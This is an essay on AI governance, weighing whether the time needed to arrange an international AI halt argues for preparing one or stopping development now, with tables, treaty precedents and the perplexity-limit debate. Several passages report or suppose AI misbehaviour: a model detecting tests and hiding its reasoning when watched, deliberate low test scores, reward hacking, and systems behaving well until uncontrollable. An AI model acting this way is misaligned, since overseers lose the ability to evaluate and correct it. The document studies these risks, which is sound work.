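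The argument also lacks a criterion for when to stop waiting. Researchers will probably learn more from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026, and somebody could use that as a reason to wait again. At some point the next model will be so dangerous that the risk of building it outweighs what researchers could learn from it, and its developers won't be able to prove afterwards that they have deleted it. Amodei evidently thinks that point is close, but others who accept his reasoning could put it years later.

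The most serious objection to waiting is that a decisive warning may come too late or never. *The Closing Window* points out that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to tell whether a system could set off runaway AI development. Governments might recognise the point of no return only after passing it. A system that behaved well until people could no longer stop it would give no warning.

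Even a real warning can be ambiguous and leave little time. Amodei admits that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Yet he fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. If he is right, governments had no more time after the attack than the United States and Russia needed just to negotiate New START, the quickest of the nine arms control treaties.

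The prospect of better verification tools is another reason to wait, but only if engineers are working on them in the meantime. More capable AI could help both build and defeat these tools. Scher and Thiergart note that one leading security standard defines the most dangerous attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state with expert-level AI might assign 100,000 AI systems to an attack. Inspectors could update their software in response, but replacing the security hardware on millions of chips would take much longer.

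### Measurements and guesses

Researchers have measured several of these changes, but nobody has measured how they affect a halt, because no government has tried one. The ratings in the last column of the table come from *The Closing Window* and are the judgement of a researcher at MIRI, which wants a halt.

| Change | What researchers have measured | What is still conjecture | How hard it is to reverse |
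|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Less compute needed for a given capability, with a wide margin of error | How small a dangerous run could be | Almost impossible |
| Training across many sites | Success with fairly small models | Whether a state could secretly train a frontier model this way | Difficult |
| Untracked chips | Smuggling into China, roughly | How many chips a determined government couldn't find | Difficult |
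| Published models | How far open models trail closed ones | When a published model will be dangerous enough to undermine a halt | Almost impossible |
| Growing interests | Very little | Whether they would make governments refuse | Difficult for public dependence, easier for company influence |

The biggest conjecture is that AI will take over the research that improves algorithms, in which case past rates would be a poor guide. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. It did so in 49% of simulations, though the model leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments. The most important unknown was how quickly AI gets more done with the same compute. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the fifth of simulations where that rate was fastest, and in none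 of the fifth where it was slowest. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

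## Whether the argument supports preparing or stopping now

A long lead time is a reason to begin preparing for a halt, but on its own it isn't a reason to stop developing AI today. Suppose governments could arrange a worldwide halt, with working verification, in a week. Nobody would need to prepare years ahead, yet anyone who thought the next model might be fatal would still want to stop now. Or suppose a halt takes ten years to arrange and everybody knows that superintelligence will arrive in 2080. Governments should start preparing by 2070, but they could let companies keep building new models for most of that time.

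Preparing needs less justification than stopping because it costs much less. If the median timeline is ten years and an agreement takes six, starting now instead of in three years lowers the chance of being too late by 12.4 percentage points. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the world will need a halt, and a one-in-five chance that diplomacy succeeds, the benefit shrinks to about 0.6 points. Because being late could mean extinction, even that benefit justifies spending a few billion dollars on negotiators, inspectors and chip security.

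A verified international halt can't begin this year, so "stop now" means stopping unilaterally as far as possible while governments build the agreement, then applying its restrictions as soon as it works. The alternative is to wait to stop until a trigger occurs, which is a warning sign the parties have defined in advance.

### What an immediate stop also needs

The case for stopping now rests on four further claims:

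1. Nobody can see the danger line in advance.
2. AI may cross it before the agreement is ready.
3. If governments prepared a brake and waited, they would not pull it in time.
4. The benefits lost by stopping are smaller than the risk removed.

An advocate might manage without one of the claims about waiting, but not without the claim about benefits.

Scher argued for stopping now or "pretty soon" because nobody knows where the line is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, partly agrees. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), he writes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear as OpenAI's models improved. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at the next stage, doesn't know what they will be, and accepts that OpenAI may not be testing for them. The tests are also getting less reliable. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI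 on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it.

Governments could stop well short of a dangerous level of AI capability without knowing exactly where it lies. For example, AI would probably be able to break into single companies before it could take over the whole internet, so governments could stop at the lesser ability. This approach fails if AI skips the lesser stages. Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, argued in TIME that one more breakthrough like the transformer might bring human-level AI within a few months of training. Uncertainty about where the danger begins therefore justifies a safety margin, but it justifies stopping today only for someone who thinks today's models are already inside that margin.

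The possibility of crossing the line early is where lead time does bear on stopping. The longer an agreement takes, the longer the world goes without it, and preparation does nothing to protect anyone in the meantime. If a pause simply postponed superintelligence by as long as Scher and colleagues guess, six months for an American one and two years for a joint one with China, it would change the chance that a six-year agreement comes too late as follows:

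| Median arrival | Nobody pauses | US pauses alone | US and China pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34.0% | 31.7% | 24.2% |
| 2 years | 87.5% | 85.1% | 75.0% |

An American pause alone achieves little. A joint pause helps about as much as starting work on the agreement three years sooner, and more than that on the shorter timeline.

The American figure could be too low. AI Futures Project thinks Washington could make its companies slow down today with almost no further preparation. It expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer methods to steal. In *America First*, mtslive points out that the need for global coordination depends on the idea that China might overtake the United States, and maintains that only one country can build a frontier model. If the American lead is that secure, the United States could gain more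 time by acting alone and would have less need for a treaty that is slow to set up, at least at first.

Others doubt that any line is near. When Anthropic warned in June 2026 about AI that builds its own successors, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no real cause for concern and expected progress simply to continue. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled makes his view harder to defend, although faster progress doesn't show how far away the line is.

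Some evidence supports the claim that nobody would use a prepared mechanism for halting AI development. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. According to Rodriguez, outside testers told the company that they couldn't say whether Astra was safe, and it released the model anyway. But OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for safety work in September 2026, and the American government kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks that summer. Companies and governments are evidently willing to halt training or delay releases, though so far only for weeks.

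The claim that governments wouldn't stop later, even with a clear warning and a tested way to halt development, may also undermine the case for stopping now. It is hard to see why they would stop today, when they have neither. Anyone who relies on the claim has to explain why governments are more willing to stop now than they will be later. The most likely explanation is that AI companies will be richer and more influential by then. That is plausible, but a serious accident could outweigh the companies' added influence.

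### What a year of delay costs

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Existing models would remain available during a halt, and Semafor argues that their capabilities alone could support years of innovation and growth, but people would lose whatever the next models could have added.

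The longer a halt lasts, the more it must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 62 million people die each year, out of 8.2 billion. If the delayed AI would have prevented all those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a rough calculation counting only people alive now implies that a one-year halt would have to reduce the risk by at least about 0.76 percentage points. If the AI would have prevented a quarter of the deaths, the figure is 0.19 points. For a thirty-year halt, the reduction would have to be about 23 points under the first assumption and 6 points under the second.

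Nate Soares of MIRI says experts are divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it at 90% or more. At 90%, even a very long halt could easily be justified. At 2%, removing the entire risk could justify a halt of between two and a half and ten years, but not thirty. Most people who die are old, so counting years of life instead of lives would strengthen the case for longer halts, and counting future generations would strengthen it far more.

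The calculation is about how much risk a halt removes. If companies resume after three years knowing no more about alignment than before, the halt has only postponed the risk. The halt's value depends on what researchers do during it and whether they can do that work with existing models.

### Who wants to prepare, slow down or stop

The largest public call for preparation is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces the text with 1,224 signatories. The signatories say the world lacks the tools to pace AI progress, and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*,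 quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don’t want a pause."

The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. By one count that evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

Several signatories gave reasons that amount to the lead-time argument. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might need a slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, at short notice, and that it was prudent to build the trust and infrastructure for one. Neither had to predict when superintelligence would arrive. Mowshowitz thinks people with very different views of the danger could sign the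 same text because it separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one.

Soares thought the statement played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, officials would close it at once, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. His argument depends on the size of the risk, not on how long it would take to build the means to halt AI development.

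In the South China Morning Post in 2025, Barten proposed a conditional treaty in which the United States, China and others would agree now to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. He presented it as a solution to uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive. People who expect it in two or three years and people who expect it in ten or more could sign the same treaty, because it would restrict nothing until the danger was close. Barten built on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended in 2024.

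The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the summer of 2026, combines preparation with a planned stop. According to Semafor, the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years so that the industry could build safeguards, then resume. Semafor's reviewer liked its optimism about growth but compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put politics and greed aside. The project later suggested that the United States might more realistically start with rules for its own companies and then extend them to other countries.

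Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. In September 2026 he proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-level access who would check its safety practices and report incidents, much as some banking supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with China. He also cited lead times as a reason for companies to start voluntarily. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws can take time while AI advances quickly, so companies should set standards in parallel.

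In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the point about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that China doesn't join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. That question matters here because the agreement MIRI wants governments to prepare would include China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei's September essay listed four levels of possible coordination with China, the highest being a full pause, so he doesn't seem to have ruled it out in principle.

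Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original training date or will see the new one, so nobody can confirm the delay. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days, and the AI Futures Project has suggested nine months.

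MIRI and PauseAI want development to stop as soon as possible. ControlAI is usually grouped with them, but its head, Andrea Miotti, has proposed capping training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft. His cap would stop the very largest training runs and leave much development legal.

### Who would pull the trigger

Under a conditional treaty, the parties have to agree on what should trigger the restrictions, rather than on when superintelligence will arrive. This doesn't shorten the preparation, because they still have to record the chips and have inspectors in place beforehand, as they would under a treaty that applies at once. Otherwise, they would start building the checks only once the warning sign appeared, when they already needed them.

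Barten would leave the measuring to the public AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries, because they are independent of the companies. The institutes are less independent of their governments, and a government whose companies are ahead would not welcome a finding that it must stop. Evaluators embedded in the companies would see more, but Mowshowitz reports that companies have held back some of the access they promised to protect their intellectual property. American companies will be even warier of Chinese evaluators than of those they chose themselves.

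The parties also have to choose what to measure. Training compute is the easiest to define, but Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. None of those models would have reached a trigger set at Miotti's 10²⁷.

Estimated risk comes closest to what people care about, but the proposed thresholds differ by a factor of more than 5,000. Barten would let a company proceed if it could show that the chance of losing control was below 0.002% a year, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. In an illustrative example, the AI Futures Project allows each company a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, or about 11% a year. The project chose this figure as roughly the lowest risk the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China, and admits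 that it is "enormously high".

Companies normally want their models to score well on tests, but if a high score triggered a halt in development, they would want their models to score badly. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect deliberately low scores by giving a model extra training on the tested skill and seeing whether it suddenly improved. Another problem is that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it, so the trigger has to respond to something that comes before a dangerous model exists.

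*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for companies, shows how a shared trigger might work. If a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would have to pause related work and notify the other developers, who would have to pause theirs too because of a competitor's result. They would resume after analysing the danger and taking precautions.

Whether states would honour a trigger probably depends on what happens if they do nothing. The European Union's budget rules had an easily measured trigger, a deficit above 3% of national income. France and Germany exceeded it and nobody disputed the figures, but moving towards penalties needed a vote of finance ministers, who declined to take the next step in November 2003. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by contrast, if a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless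 the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

For AI, this suggests a treaty under which development stops at a stated level unless the parties agree to continue. A government that wanted to continue would then have to persuade the others, whereas if stopping required a vote, it would only have to block that vote. Even so, the Russian and Chinese response shows that a great power can ignore an automatic rule. The trigger would work best on states that already feared the technology more than falling behind.

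### A limit based on predicting text

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made the most specific proposal for a trigger. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The test for the first limit would be monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

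Their main yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it hasn't seen. It applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, the company's main test text. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, that corresponds to giving the right token a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%, and the model that began producing major mathematical results had a loss of about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%. He proposes that developers commit to not crossing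 a shared limit until they reach a milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers, whether humans or AI did the research. It has also remained informative for years, while benchmarks go out of date once models master them. But Pachocki acknowledges that companies test on different text, that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, that it misses progress after pretraining, and that nobody knows the lowest possible value. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

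Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding success. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability:

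| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern: scores rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet, while loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss also barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A trigger based on loss would have given no warning during one of the fastest periods of progress so far.

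Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an absurd example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. Auditors would notice that, but might miss subtler tricks.

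Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards dishonestly. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fall as its pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A cap might therefore favour less trustworthy models. But Kaplan acknowledges that larger models are also better at noticing tests, so their lower scores may partly come from behaving better when they notice they are being tested.

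These criticisms defeat a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI's leaders wanted to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Larsen and colleagues consider the proposal incomplete but still helpful, because the first shared standard would give companies something to improve. They would want a reasonable third party to adjudicate, but OpenAI named none. Kaplan prefers combining capability scores after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and embedded auditors.

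All of these measurements have to come from inside a company, because satellites can't measure loss. Two companies' figures are comparable only if somebody runs both models on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble such a text for American companies. Using it to compare American and Chinese models would require either inspectors inside the companies or the secure hardware that engineers haven't finished.

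### Objections to stopping early

One objection is that after a halt, researchers would face a sudden jump in capability instead of a series of smaller steps, a problem often called an overhang. If chip sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, a company that resumes training after a three-year halt could have about 16 times as much compute as before. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the effective compute for its first new model could be more than 400 times as great.

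Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that governments could lift the limits gradually or never. MIRI's draft would also restrict research and keep chips under supervision, leaving much less research and hardware to fuel a surge. A stop that governments improvised tomorrow would have none of these protections, so the objection applies much more strongly to stopping before the preparations are complete.

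A halt may also end before it is most needed. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that rules that slow AI research by a constant amount add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is more useful later, when the risk is higher and AI systems can help with alignment and governance. If voters and companies would tolerate only two years of restraint, it would be better to use them just before the danger than in 2027.

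If the halt is saved for later, nobody may recognise the right moment, and the AI systems that were supposed to help might not be trustworthy. A halt also need not have a fixed length, as MIRI's draft shows. The argument for waiting is a good objection to a short, unverified stop, which might use up political goodwill and leave governments reluctant to try again.

On long timelines, alignment researchers may succeed before anyone can build a superintelligence. The chance that superintelligence arrives within six years is 12.9% if the median arrival time is thirty years away and 87.5% if it is two years away. A stop over those six years would therefore be nearly seven times as likely to prevent an arrival on the short timeline, but it would give up six years of progress on either.

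Advocates of stopping can rightly answer that nobody knows which timeline is correct, and that a halt gives alignment researchers more time in any case. But someone who expects a thirty-year timeline can get most of the protection from preparing, because a treaty and the means to verify it would probably be ready long before they were needed. Demanding a halt today would therefore lose many people with long timelines whom the lead-time argument could otherwise persuade.

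### Whether demanding a stop helps preparation

The success of "Pacing the Frontier" suggests that asking only for preparation attracts people who would reject a demand to stop. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, noticed that many opponents ignored the distinction between preparing and stopping. Some treat any groundwork for cooperation as a step towards "international tyranny". Officials may refuse to build a chip registry if they believe that any such registry is the beginning of a ban.

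Moderate proposals can be rejected too. Amodei asked only for a slower pace, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's support for export controls can't have helped his case in Beijing, where a proposal to stop everyone at the same level might look somewhat fairer.

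If advocates ask only for preparation, officials may conclude that the matter isn't urgent. They are unlikely to pay for thousands of inspectors to guard against a risk that experts describe in cautious language. People who say plainly that AI could kill everyone, and that development should stop, give governments a reason to prepare and make a chip registry look moderate by comparison. Companies can also use preparation as an excuse, supporting work on a way to halt AI development while they keep speeding it up for years.

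The American movement for a nuclear freeze is a partial precedent. From 1980 its supporters demanded that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983. Reagan opposed the freeze, and it never happened. But he opened the START talks in June 1982, partly because of public pressure for arms control. The demand for a freeze seems to have helped bring about negotiations on reducing strategic weapons instead, though these took nine years.
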